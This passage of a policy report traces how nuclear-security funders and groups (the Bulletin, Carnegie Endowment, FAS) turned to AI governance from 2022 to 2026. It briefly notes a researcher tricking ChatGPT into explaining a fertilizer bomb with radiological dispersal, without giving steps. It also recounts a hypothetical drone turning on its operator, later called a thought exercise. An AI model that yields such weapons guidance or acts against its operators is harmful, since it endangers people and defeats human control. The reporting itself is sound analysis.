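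Toma's forecast depended on these plans. She subtracted Longview's expected $10 million a year from MacArthur's $15 million and concluded that the field would be only about $5 million short after 2023. Her June 2022 report also praised Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for understanding that donors need political power to change policy.

FTX collapsed that November. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, would have provided about $10 million a year for nuclear work. In December Longview added a note to its announcement saying the size of its program was now undecided and it was looking for new funders. It had only about $500,000 to give for nuclear policy in 2023. Without Longview's $10 million, Toma's shortfall grows from $5 million to $15 million.

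Open Philanthropy did not make up the difference. It had become more selective and was concentrating on AI safety and biosecurity. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* reports that opportunities to fund AI safety multiplied after FTX's collapse, while effective altruists gave nuclear security almost nothing. MacArthur had set aside a budget for nuclear weapons, but these donors compared nuclear war with other catastrophes and usually chose to fund AI work. Longview and Founders Pledge kept nuclear funds open, and both joined a 2025 consortium with the Carnegie Corporation of New York.

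In 2022, Toma thought the funding shortage might push nuclear groups away from AI rather than toward it. Most money for work on new technologies and nuclear risk came from the Carnegie Corporation and Open Philanthropy, and she expected the shortage to make funders choose between such work and rescuing established organizations. She hoped new donors would take up questions including how military AI affects the command of nuclear forces.

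### The case for a shake-up

Some effective altruists thought MacArthur's departure might bring "creative destruction," in which weak organizations close and better ideas replace them. Toma, who worked in the field, made a similar argument. She wrote that little had changed since the antinuclear campaigns of the 1980s, and that some funders kept favorite groups on "philanthropic life-support" out of ego or habit, giving them enough to survive but not enough to do good work. She had closed an organization herself and thought others should consider closing or merging. She also argued that money committed over the next three years would shape the field for decades, so a new donor could have unusual influence.

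Toma was highly confident that losing this money would cause a "massive, potentially irreversible" loss of expertise, and she warned that rebuilding a field from nothing would cost far more than repairing the existing one.

Others objected to the standard MacArthur had used. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said that experts and governments had been trying to limit nuclear material since the 1960s, so nobody should expect a breakthrough in five or ten years. Tierney pointed out that treaties since the Reagan administration had helped reduce the world's arsenals from over 70,000 weapons to fewer than 15,000. Krepon argued that success in this field often means that something does not happen, and counted every year without a nuclear disaster as a return on the money.

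Krepon's argument is too broad, because it would justify any grant made in a year without a nuclear war. Kimball's is stronger. A foundation that gives itself ten years to eliminate something governments have produced for 80 years will probably fail, and that failure is weak evidence about the quality of its grantees' work.

MacArthur's evaluators found some support for the field's critics. The same people had led the field for decades, and newcomers struggled to establish themselves. But a few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of color who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. If that was typical, the cuts were driving out the newcomers that reform was supposed to attract.

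## The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and the 2023 debate over a nuclear model for AI

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in the fall of 2022, around the time FTX's collapse deprived the nuclear field of its most promising new source of funding. ChatGPT gained a million users in days and 100 million in months, as Klyman and Piliero (2024) later recalled in the Bulletin article *AI and the A-bomb*.

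By the next spring, leaders of AI companies were comparing their technology to nuclear weapons. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the IAEA's creation was a precedent for regulating a new technology, according to Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. On May 22, he and his cofounders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority for "superintelligent" AI, modeled on the IAEA, Quartz reported. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, also proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA. Altman also suggested an AI counterpart to the US agency that regulates nuclear power plants, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

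At the end of the month, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. They declared that preventing AI from wiping out humanity deserved the same worldwide attention as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), later called it misleading to equate AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, and warned of the all-or-nothing thinking that had made the arms race so dangerous.

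Until then, nuclear specialists had worked mostly on AI in nuclear systems. RAND and SIPRI had set aside more powerful AI as either too remote or beyond the reach of nuclear policy. Now the companies building it wanted to use the nuclear field's best-known institution as a model, and the specialists knew a great deal about why that institution works.

### The specialists' objections

Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research center, replied in the Bulletin on June 9 with *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023). He accepted that safeguards work for nuclear material but thought they were a poor model for artificial general intelligence. Two specialists, Afina and Lewis (2023), reached the same conclusion that month in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for Chatham House,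 a London policy institute. They said the comparison was distorting the whole discussion of regulation.

FAS's contribution was a Vox article, *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, by Divyansh Kaushik, who worked on technology policy, and Matt Korda, who helps compile the Nuclear Notebook. They complained about sensational coverage, citing a widely repeated story about an Air Force simulation in which a drone tried to eliminate its own operator. The simulation never took place, and the officer who told the story later called it a thought exercise. But Kaushik and Korda did not dismiss the risks, including AI-assisted weapons development. One of them had tricked ChatGPT into explaining how to make a fertilizer bomb and adapt it to spread radioactive material.

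Three objections recur in these articles. The most technical one is about material. Nuclear controls depend on uranium and plutonium, and Afina and Lewis pointed out that inspectors can detect even tiny traces of them. But AI is mostly software, which people can copy, and some developers publish their models for anyone to use.

Backovsky and Bryson, two scholars at the Hertie School in Berlin, replied in *Going Nuclear?* that digital technology is physical too. Computation takes space, energy and chips, and American export controls on advanced chips already resemble the controls on some nuclear equipment. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) describes two more detailed versions of this reply. Girish Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments can control chips in a way they cannot control data or algorithms, because chips are tangible and come from a concentrated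 supply chain. Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear arms control for lessons about AI treaties, thought that checking compliance with such treaties could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons. That would require negotiators to focus on things they can verify, such as chips, and to develop the verification methods in advance.

Sastry's team also conceded two weaknesses in chip controls. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to find than hidden uranium. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, others can run the model without training it again. Chip controls are therefore useful when the danger comes from training a new, more powerful system, but Afina and Lewis's objection still applies to models already in circulation, which the controls do little to address.

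The second objection, which Ankit Panda later raised too, is that private companies dominate AI. Kaushik and Korda noted that only states could use nuclear weapons, while both governments and private citizens can use AI with relative ease. Stewart also stressed the role of private enterprise, according to *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, Digital Watch's summary of his article. Companies also had AI first. The American government, by contrast, kept nuclear technology almost entirely for military use in the 1940s and opened it to business only in the 1950s, according to a 2023 commentary from RSIS, a Singapore institute.

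Backovsky and Bryson replied that the IAEA already audits private installations as well as public ones. They are right, but inspectors can enter a private plant because its government has agreed to it, so private ownership matters less than whether governments will consent. Kaushik and Korda's point about ordinary users also does not apply to OpenAI's proposal, which would have covered only AI beyond human intelligence. Kaushik and Korda were describing a field that runs from social media algorithms to medical diagnosis, and nobody had suggested inspecting all of it.

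The last objection is that nobody has agreed on what the danger is. Stewart wrote that researchers had not yet established any credible path by which AI could destroy the world, and that states act together only once they agree that a threat is real and how to define it. He wanted researchers to study those paths before anyone designed controls. Afina and Lewis saw no "hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk and thought that talk of one drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. AI inspectors would also need a definition of misuse as clear as the IAEA's.

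History mostly supports Stewart's account of when governments act. Hatz cites Katja Grace's study of the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed and had limited success at best. Governments seriously discussed international control only near the end of the war and after it, when the bomb's power was clear. But this history is a weak argument for waiting. Backovsky and Bryson noted that the IAEA opened more than a decade after Hiroshima, and they thought action on AI could not wait that long.

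Researchers have since produced the kind of specific evidence Stewart asked for, when AI-redesigned proteins evaded DNA screening software in an experiment. The experiment shows part of how AI could contribute to biological weapons, but it does not settle whether people could lose control of an AI system.

The two sides were closer on remedies than the titles of their articles suggest. Afina and Lewis proposed something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments, plus an international body for gathering evidence, modeled on the UN's climate panel. Backovsky and Bryson also did not want to copy nuclear safeguards in detail. They admired the IAEA's independence. In 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, contradicting the United States. Bryson had been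 an expert for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group whose terms barred it from developing norms or working on national defense. She and Backovsky thought AI needed a body with both technical skill and political authority.

Not every nuclear group rejected the comparison. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation used it to argue for regulating AI, and warned that AI is easier to develop covertly than nuclear weapons. Afina and Lewis had concluded from much the same fact that IAEA-style controls would fail.

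### What the nuclear comparison has been used for

Hatz, of Uppsala University in Sweden, searched academic databases and the web for works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. The 43 works she found cover more than the IAEA. Some study the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists and governments first tried to control it. Others study international institutions, rivalry between states, or the safety rules a country might impose on its own developers. The works on safety rules borrow from nuclear power regulation, for example the principle that an operator must show in advance that risks stay below a set limit.

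Like Stewart, most of the writers Hatz reviewed on the "IAEA for AI" stressed its limits. But Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, and she gives three uses.

One use of the nuclear comparison is to supply concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction." In their version, states refrain from seeking dominance through superintelligence because rivals could sabotage the project. Another team combined the logic of arms races and patent races and found that spending on safety can raise the total risk, because developers release immature systems sooner.

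The nuclear comparison also offers warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the UN, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and a RAND team concluded that rivals would see a similar AI plan the same way. Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and inferred that a leading AI developer could not count on secrecy to keep rivals far behind. It would therefore have little time for safety work if it left that until the end.

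Early proposals for atomic energy make bold proposals for AI easier to discuss. In the 1940s, physicists and officials seriously suggested that nations give up control of atomic energy, and some scholars now propose similar international control of advanced AI.

Hatz makes a good case that people can still learn from a failed analogy, but the way she chose the works favors her conclusion. She left out works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage closely enough with a nuclear case, so most of the writers she reviewed had already decided that nuclear history was worth studying. She also excluded arguments for extending existing agreements to military uses of AI, so the review covers little of the work that SIPRI and NTI had done on AI in nuclear systems.

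Outside universities, people have used the comparison for nearly the opposite purpose. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI. The next February the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites both and thinks the nuclear analogy has prevailed over all others. She finds it helpful on one point, the danger of giving one person too much power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others might use to harm millions. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) later argued against the nonproliferation model and favored separate rules for each sector. The nuclear specialists had warned in 2023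 that the comparison would lead to the wrong controls, but they said less about whether it might encourage a race.

### The Bulletin's AI coverage

The Bulletin had published on AI well before ChatGPT. Edward Geist, later an author of RAND's study, argued there in 2016 that it was already too late to stop an AI arms race and that governments should manage it instead. In 2023 the subject became routine. The magazine's June 12 newsletter (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) promoted Stewart's article and one by the philosopher Nate Sharadin, who wanted limits on the publication of AI research. Both appeared under "disruptive technologies," the magazine's heading for AI and biotechnology, while a third article, on AI and national security, appeared under "nuclear risk." The newsletter also advertised a podcast in which Sara Goudarzi, a Bulletin editor, rejected the image of AI as a storm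 beyond human control and said people could choose how to use it.

The magazine has also run a series called "The AI Power Trip" with funding from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that paid for FAS's 2026 meeting. The institute already considered the subject urgent. The Bulletin's AI coverage has included both Stewart's skepticism and calls for tighter control.

People with nuclear backgrounds still run much of the organization. Its president, Alexandra Bell, came from the State Department's arms control bureau. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) has biographies of the 17 members of the Science and Security Board, the group responsible for the Clock. One of them, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, researches AI professionally. At least seven have worked on nuclear weapons or nuclear policy, including Jon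 Wolfsthal of FAS and Jill Hruby, who wrote NTI's study of AI and then ran the American warhead agency before joining the board. The board is well equipped to judge AI in nuclear systems, but on frontier AI it depends heavily on Mitchell and on outside advice.

Recent articles often discuss AI and nuclear weapons together. In July 2026, more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed a declaration in Rome on the two technologies. Participants warned that combining them was rapidly eroding human control over decisions on which survival depends, and called for an end to both arms races (Diaz-Maurin, 2026, *AI for peace*).

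### AI in the Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin's editors regard AI as consistent with the Clock's purpose. John Mecklin, then editor-in-chief, defended the Clock's wider scope in an article reposted by Strategic Study India (2019). He quoted Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor who first set the Clock, who had expected the bomb to be only "the first of many dangerous presents from Pandora's box of modern science." By 2019, Mecklin listed AI among the technologies the board considered, along with cyberattacks and synthetic biology.

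AI had become part of the publicity around the Clock several years earlier. Soon after OpenAI's founding in December 2015, the technology site TechRadar ran Fitzsimmons's *Scientists behind Doomsday Clock warn of impending Skynet future*, whose title refers to the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. The board, however, opened the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2017 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2017) with nuclear weapons and climate change as humanity's most pressing existential threats. The Future of Life Institute (2017), reporting the same announcement, put AI on its own list of growing existential threats. In the Bulletin's *2018 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2018), the magazine's president wrote that nuclear danger "takes center stage."

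The board took up the 2023 debate the following January in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024), which called generative AI the previous year's most significant development in disruptive technology. The board reported that some respected experts feared an existential risk, but it called the point "highly contested" because others thought it speculative and a distraction from immediate harms. It was more definite about biology. In a passage quoted in Tech.co's *What Is the Doomsday Clock and How Is AI Impacting It?*, it singled out the possibility that AI tools "may radically empower individuals to misuse biology."

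The 2026 statement has more on AI, but most of it concerns specific uses. The board worried about AI-designed pathogens, faked videos and false information, and AI in military command. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision on nuclear use, but that AI might become part of the systems that support that decision. The Bulletin warned that relying too heavily on systems nobody can see into could be seriously dangerous even with a human in the loop. Two of the board's four main recommendations involved AI. It called for talks among the United States, Russia and China on military AI, particularly in nuclear command, and for measures against using AI to make biological threats. The board did not discuss people losing control of a highly capable AI system, the fear that had started the 2023 debate.

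The Clock's settings since 2020 give little sign of AI's growing importance. The reasons in the table come from the board's own summaries.

| January | Time to midnight | Change from the year before | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 100 seconds | 20 seconds closer | Nuclear war and climate change, made worse by information warfare |
| 2021 and 2022 | 100 seconds | none | Leaders' failure to reduce existing dangers |
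| 2023 | 90 seconds | 10 seconds closer | Mainly the war in Ukraine |
| 2024 | 90 seconds | none | Danger still at an unprecedented level |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | 1 second closer | Continued failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | 4 seconds closer | Great-power rivalry and failed leadership |

The Clock did not move in 2024, although the board said AI had advanced dramatically over the previous year. The members may have thought AI risk was too uncertain to count, small compared with the war in Ukraine, or offset by something else, such as a lower chance of nuclear war. Readers cannot tell which from the Clock's setting alone.

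A single figure does have an advantage, because the dangers affect each other. An AI error in a warning system could help start a nuclear war, and a faked video could make a crisis harder to calm. Separate clocks for AI and nuclear weapons would have to count such a risk twice or assign it arbitrarily to one of them. The Clock also draws the attention of an international audience to AI, including people who might never read a report on nuclear command.

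The Doomsday Clock's figure has no unit, and the board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists does not publish how much weight it gives each danger. The *2025 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2025) explains that the board moved the Clock by one second to send a "stark signal" because the world was already so close to catastrophe. The size of the move was a choice about communication rather than a measurement.

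The clock's single number also cannot show that experts disagree about different things for nuclear war and AI. They know how a nuclear war would kill people and argue about how likely one is, but with frontier AI, as Stewart pointed out, they still argue about how a catastrophe would happen at all. The board can explain that disagreement in its text, as it did in 2024. It also sets the time only once a year, in January, which is slow for a technology that can change greatly within a year.

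## The Carnegie Endowment's AI work

The Carnegie Endowment built a separate technology program and staffed it mostly with people hired from outside the nuclear field, whereas the Bulletin added AI to its existing Doomsday Clock.

The Endowment is a think tank that receives grants from Carnegie Corporation of New York, a separate foundation. The foundation's international program has more than $70 million a year to spend, according to The NonProfit Times' *Tepperman New VP At Carnegie Corporation*.

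### From cyber policy to AI

The technology program grew out of work on cyberattacks. In October 2015 the Endowment hired Tim Maurer from New America, another Washington think tank, to help lead a project on norms for offensive cyber operations, according to the Endowment's *Carnegie Appoints Expert for New Cyberpolicy Initiative* (2015). His two colleagues on the project were nuclear specialists. George Perkovich, a vice president for studies, had written a prizewinning history of India's bomb, and Ariel Levite was an associate of the Endowment's Nuclear Policy Program. The Hewlett Foundation, which had made its last nuclear grants in 2014, gave the cyber work $2 million over two years, the news site MeriTalk reported.

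In *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, Perkovich and Levite collected essays that use analogies to explain cyber weapons, cyber wars and efforts to prevent them. James Acton, another of the Endowment's nuclear scholars, contributed to the book. Later writers also used analogy when they compared AI to nuclear weapons.

In March 2017 the Carnegie Endowment (2017) announced a Technology and International Affairs Program, which would build on the cyber project and cover AI and biotechnology. Perkovich led it at first, so the Endowment's AI work formally began under a nuclear scholar, more than five years before ChatGPT's release.

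The directors who followed came from other fields. Katherine Charlet, who took over that July, had been a senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie Names Director for New Technology and International Affairs Program* (2017). Marjory Blumenthal, a later director, had worked on AI and other new technologies at RAND and, before that, had run the staff of the president's science advisers, according to OECD's *Marjory Blumenthal*. Jon Bateman and Arthur Nelson now run the program together. Bateman was a director for cyber strategy at the Pentagon, and Nelson worked on election security and cybersecurity. Charlotte Stanton, an early fellow who focused on AI, also opened an office in Silicon Valley but has since left.

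AI became "a major priority" for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, according to its *Annual Report* (2024). By then Perkovich had for years supervised the South Asia program as well as the technology and nuclear programs, which made it easy for Levite to work in both of the latter. In 2024 Levite wrote with Toby Dalton, co-director of the nuclear program, about how Iran uses its position just short of having a bomb. That year he also led a project that persuaded seven major cloud companies to adopt common standards for keeping their services running. The project was closer to what AI governance requires than most nuclear diplomacy is, because the parties were private firms.

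However, the two programs did not merge their research. At the end of 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) asked the director of each program to pick one standout piece from that year. The technology program's director picked an article on AI chip exports, and the nuclear program's director picked a paper on North Korea. The directors of the Africa and California programs also picked work on AI, so the subject had spread through the Endowment without becoming central to its nuclear program. One choice per program is weak evidence, but the staff lists support the same conclusion.

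### Who does the AI work

Corey Hinderstein joined the Endowment in February 2025 (Export Compliance Daily, *Former US Nuclear Arms Control Official Joins Carnegie*, 2025) and took charge of the technology, nuclear and climate programs. Perkovich, whose vice presidency had ended in 2024, stayed on as a senior fellow in the nuclear program.

Hinderstein has spent almost her entire career on nuclear issues. She was a vice president at NTI, where she worked on the international nuclear fuel cycle. In 2021 the Senate confirmed her to run nonproliferation work at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that Jill Hruby headed, and she later served as its acting second-in-command. In 2010 she edited a book on how to monitor, verify and enforce the abolition of nuclear weapons (Carnegie Endowment, *Corey Hinderstein*). She therefore knows a great deal about verification, one of the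 main unsolved problems in proposals to limit AI.

The fellows who write about AI have different backgrounds. Scott Singer's biography lists a doctorate in international relations from Oxford, where he co-founded a group that studies Chinese policy. Sam Winter-Levy edited at *Foreign Affairs*, reported for *The Economist* and wrote his dissertation on proxy wars. Anton Leicht worked in German and European politics and wrote his dissertation on democratic oversight of AI agents. Matt Sheehan, who runs the Endowment's China AI Initiative with Singer, is in the Asia Program. He lived in China from 2010 to 2016, partly as a reporter, and then led research on Chinese technology at another think tank, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Matt Sheehan*.

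Carnegie Endowment's *About the Technology and International Affairs Program* lists 14 current staff members, and only Hinderstein's entry mentions nuclear policy. The Endowment therefore hired researchers for AI rather than reassigning those on its nuclear staff. Levite is a partial exception, since he took on cyber and cloud security but kept doing nuclear work.

Staff biographies do not show how the Endowment funded its AI fellows. If it used money that could have supported nuclear fellows, its nuclear work would have suffered without anyone moving from nuclear work to AI. There is little public evidence of this. In 2024 the nuclear program started a project on preventing catastrophic escalation in a war between the United States and Russia or China. The Endowment also joined NTI and Harvard's Belfer Center in a task force on nuclear proliferation, which published its recommendations in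 September 2025.

A few people write outside their own program's usual subject. Ankit Panda, whose doubts about applying nuclear safeguards to AI appeared in a paper for FAS's 2026 meeting, is a nuclear scholar who co-wrote the North Korea paper that his program picked for 2025. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a nonresident scholar in the technology program, argued in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that advances in AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and lead nuclear-armed states to mistrust each other and act dangerously. RAND and SIPRI had already studied AI in nuclear systems, but at the Endowment two technology scholars took up the subject.

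### Chips, California and the three kinds of risk

For 2025, the technology program picked an article about compute by Winter-Levy and Alasdair Phillips-Robins. The Biden administration had issued a rule limiting how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, and the Trump administration was about to repeal it. The two scholars set out the options for replacing the rule and warned that any new one would have to contend with chip smugglers, Persian Gulf states that bargain hard, and an overworked American enforcement staff.

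Their article is mainly about which countries will have powerful AI, so it does not fit fully under any of the three kinds of risk. It comes closest to risk from frontier AI itself, because governments that wanted to limit the most capable systems would probably start with the same chips. Much of the Endowment's other AI work is less related to these risks, including a survey of what Californians think of AI, a study of what the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 means for African countries, and workshops for state officials on bias and automation. AI-assisted weapons development gets less attention. The program has a biotechnology section aimed at "thwarting harmful uses," and its staff page lists one visiting scholar who specializes in the subject.

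People from the Endowment have come closest to making law in their work on frontier AI. California Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned a report on how the state should govern the most capable models. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then the Endowment's president and a former justice of the state's supreme court, co-led the group that produced it with Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Singer was the lead writer. The group favored requiring developers to disclose more about their safety practices, along with outside assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The report informed SB-53, which Singer's biography describes as the first American law on frontier AI systems.

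This was a report to the governor, however, not an Endowment publication. Cuéllar's standing in California and Singer's knowledge of AI policy probably mattered more to it than anything the Endowment had learned from nuclear diplomacy.

### Slowing AI down

In the summer of 2026, executives and employees of the leading American AI companies began to say publicly that safety might require slower development. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for companies to "pace the frontier," meaning to deliberately slow work on the most capable models. Three days later, Leicht and Singer (2026) published *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*

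Leicht described three steps. The companies would first have to agree on what to limit, which could be a model's abilities, the compute that goes into it, or the share of a company's resources that goes to new systems instead of existing ones. They would then need a way to check compliance. The most obvious way, which Amodei had suggested, was to place independent evaluators inside each company with access to its unreleased models, logs and internal messages. Government agencies could also do the checking, or the companies could inspect each other. Finally, governments would have to remove legal obstacles to such cooperation, write the agreement into law so that no company could drop out, and extend it to other countries.

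Nuclear arms control usually works in the opposite order, with governments agreeing on limits before inspectors arrive. Leicht's order reflects private companies' control of the technology, which nuclear specialists had cited in 2023 as an objection to copying the IAEA. It also makes the plan fragile. Leicht noted that nearly all of the risk would remain if even one major developer refused, and that President Trump had shown no interest. Antitrust law might stop the companies from coordinating at all.

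Agreeing on a limit may be as hard as checking that companies comply with it. Panda objected to a cap on compute on the grounds that nobody can say how much is dangerous, and Leicht's list of possible limits shows that the companies had not even settled on what to measure. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had called for tools to pace development, and Singer thought verification tools essential where trust is scarce. But he described the science behind them as "nascent," with no clear answer yet about what is technically possible.

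China is the other large uncertainty. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as "fearmongering," which Singer read as a rejection, though probably a temporary one. Two months later, in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) looked beyond official statements to Chinese technology media and their own conversations. They found skepticism but not outright rejection. Some Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted a slowdown was feasible. A few influential people in Chinese AI policy said privately that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response.

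They say the official reaction was harsh because Beijing was answering an attack. Amodei had written that America could slow down only as far as its lead over authoritarian governments allowed, and he named the Chinese Communist Party. To keep that lead, he wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on "distillation," in which developers train a model on the output of a better one. The state newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War script."

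The timing supports this reading. Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 AI company employees had all argued for slowing down in June and July, without the criticism of China, and Chinese officials had not responded. But Amodei's essay attracted much more attention than the earlier statements, so the comparison is not conclusive. The private conversations are even harder to assess, because readers do not know who took part or how much influence the participants have.

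Chip controls could preserve the lead that Amodei thinks makes a slowdown safe. But if Sheehan and Zhuang are right, the controls are also one reason Beijing is suspicious of a slowdown, so American advocates of a slowdown face an awkward choice about whether to support them.

Another Endowment scholar thought both governments had already wasted their best chance. Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, and Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, wrote that the summit might be remembered as a "fatal blunder" because the two governments and the AI industry had chosen ceremony over action. Prescott's commentary came from the Endowment's program on American foreign policy and, like the two articles on slowing development, is about risk from frontier AI itself.

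### Discretion, offices and rivals

The technology program says the Endowment's history gives it an advantage over newer AI groups. It claims more than a century of independence, global networks, and an "ironclad reputation for discretion and fair play" that lets it bring rivals together in private.

The Endowment does hold such talks. Its 2024 report mentions continuing "back-channel dialogues" between Chinese and American AI experts. In September of that year, three Endowment scholars went to Beijing for a Track 2 meeting with Tsinghua University on relations between the two countries. The report does not name the participants in the AI talks or describe any results. This is normal for private dialogue, but it means outsiders have to rely on the Endowment's word. Sheehan and Zhuang's article is better evidence, because it contains information that was missing from official statements but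 that contacts in China could provide.

The program's skill at bringing people together is easier to check when the result is public. In 2024, the Endowment held intensive discussions among companies and civil society groups that disagreed about whether developers should release powerful models for anyone to use and modify. These discussions led to a joint paper. The Endowment also says it helped start the first international scientific assessment of AI risk, which Britain led, and then worked with officials on a permanent home for such assessments at the UN.

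The Endowment also has foreign offices, which help scholars learn what other governments think. They have proved less secure than the claim suggests, and a host government can shut one down. The Moscow center, where Rose Gottemoeller had prepared for the New START negotiations, had to close after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the Endowment opened a replacement in Berlin the next year. Its China center is now registered in Singapore, although it still works with institutions in Beijing and Shanghai. Carnegie India and Carnegie Europe have both published or organized research on AI regulation.

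Recent events have made the claim that the Endowment is independent of industry harder to defend. Cuéllar stepped down in 2026, and by September he was working for Anthropic as what *Who is Tino Cuéllar* (Pho, 2026) called its "global face." Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, became president on September 28, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had announced in June. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar's move influenced what the Endowment's scholars wrote about Amodei's proposal, and Sheehan and Zhuang reported Chinese doubts about Amodei's motives plainly. Still, the Endowment's private talks depend on the trust of Chinese experts, and those who already distrust Anthropic may have doubts about an institution whose last president went to work there.

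## The Federation of American Scientists, the Arms Control Association, Stimson and Pugwash

The Carnegie Endowment hired a separate staff for its technology program, while smaller nuclear organizations have more often taken up AI through a grant, a partner, or both. In September 2024 the Future of Life Institute gave the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) $1.5 million for an 18-month project on how AI affects nuclear weapons, biology, cyberattacks and military autonomy, according to the federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024).

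The institute is best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. Its grant of about $1 million a year was large for this field. The Arms Control Association's whole annual budget was $1.6 million when MacArthur withdrew.

### FAS's workshops

Jon Wolfsthal, who directed FAS's Global Risk program and had spent his career on nuclear policy, announced the project but left FAS before it ended. Yong-Bee Lim, the program's associate director, led it to completion. Oliver Stephenson joined from FAS's AI policy team. Andrew Reddie, who founded the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California, was the senior adviser.

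FAS held six roundtables in 2025 and 2026, gave six briefings to policymakers, and published papers on NC3, military use, biology, cyberattacks, artificial general intelligence and nuclear risk. More than 300 people took part. Those who agreed to be named include James Acton and Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, Jaime Yassif of NTI, and Andrew Lohn, who co-wrote RAND's 2018 study. Others came from AI safety groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

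The first workshop, in February 2025, brought 30 people to Washington to discuss NC3. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that simple, rule-based AI already helped to combine early-warning data. Participants expected more AI to enter nuclear systems gradually. They ranked planning, targeting and advice to leaders as the most dangerous uses, much as the February 2026 participants later did. They also thought generative AI made several uses riskier. Like participants in RAND's workshops eight years earlier, they disagreed about whether leaders would trust a computer's advice. Some expected older leaders to be wary, but others said that leaders often accept AI more readily than lower ranks do.

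The workshop's most useful finding was that participants knew of no official US guidance for judging a proposal to add AI to NC3, or for comparing it with a change that needs no AI. For example, a president who did not plan to launch before enemy missiles landed would have more time to decide, which is a benefit that supporters of AI claim for it. FAS recommended making such comparisons before adopting any AI system.

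Its other recommendations were more familiar. It said the government should write human control into technical requirements and training, keep AI out of launch authority, maintain the skills of the people who run the systems, and talk to other nuclear powers, starting with a shared vocabulary. FAS thought there was still time for this because much of the American system was too old to run modern AI, so officials could decide where AI belonged while designing the replacements.

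A year later the government still had no good way to test such systems. The participants in the February 2026 meeting on nuclear risk said that testing was falling behind the uses people had in mind. They called current models "spiky," meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, which makes a general certificate of safety nearly worthless. In its March report the Federation of American Scientists listed five policy options, while noting that no participant had necessarily endorsed them:

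- set explicit limits on AI in nuclear decisions, which Congress could reinforce through oversight and the annual defense bill;
- build special tests for nuclear uses, covering false alarms, deliberate manipulation, and how well people and software perform together;
- begin with lower-risk uses such as maintenance, and require new testing and approval before a tool takes on a riskier job;
- set up regular exchanges between government, AI developers and the nuclear laboratories, including reports of incidents;
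- build international norms step by step instead of waiting for an AI version of the IAEA.

The third option addresses a danger that a ban on AI launch authority would miss. The military might approve a program to sort satellite images, later connect it to a warning display, and later still use it to draft options for a commander. No single step would look like giving a machine control of nuclear weapons, but together the steps could give the program great influence over the decision to use them. The option conflicts with the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy, adopted in January 2026, which treats military adoption of AI as a race.

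### A proposed test for AI in nuclear systems

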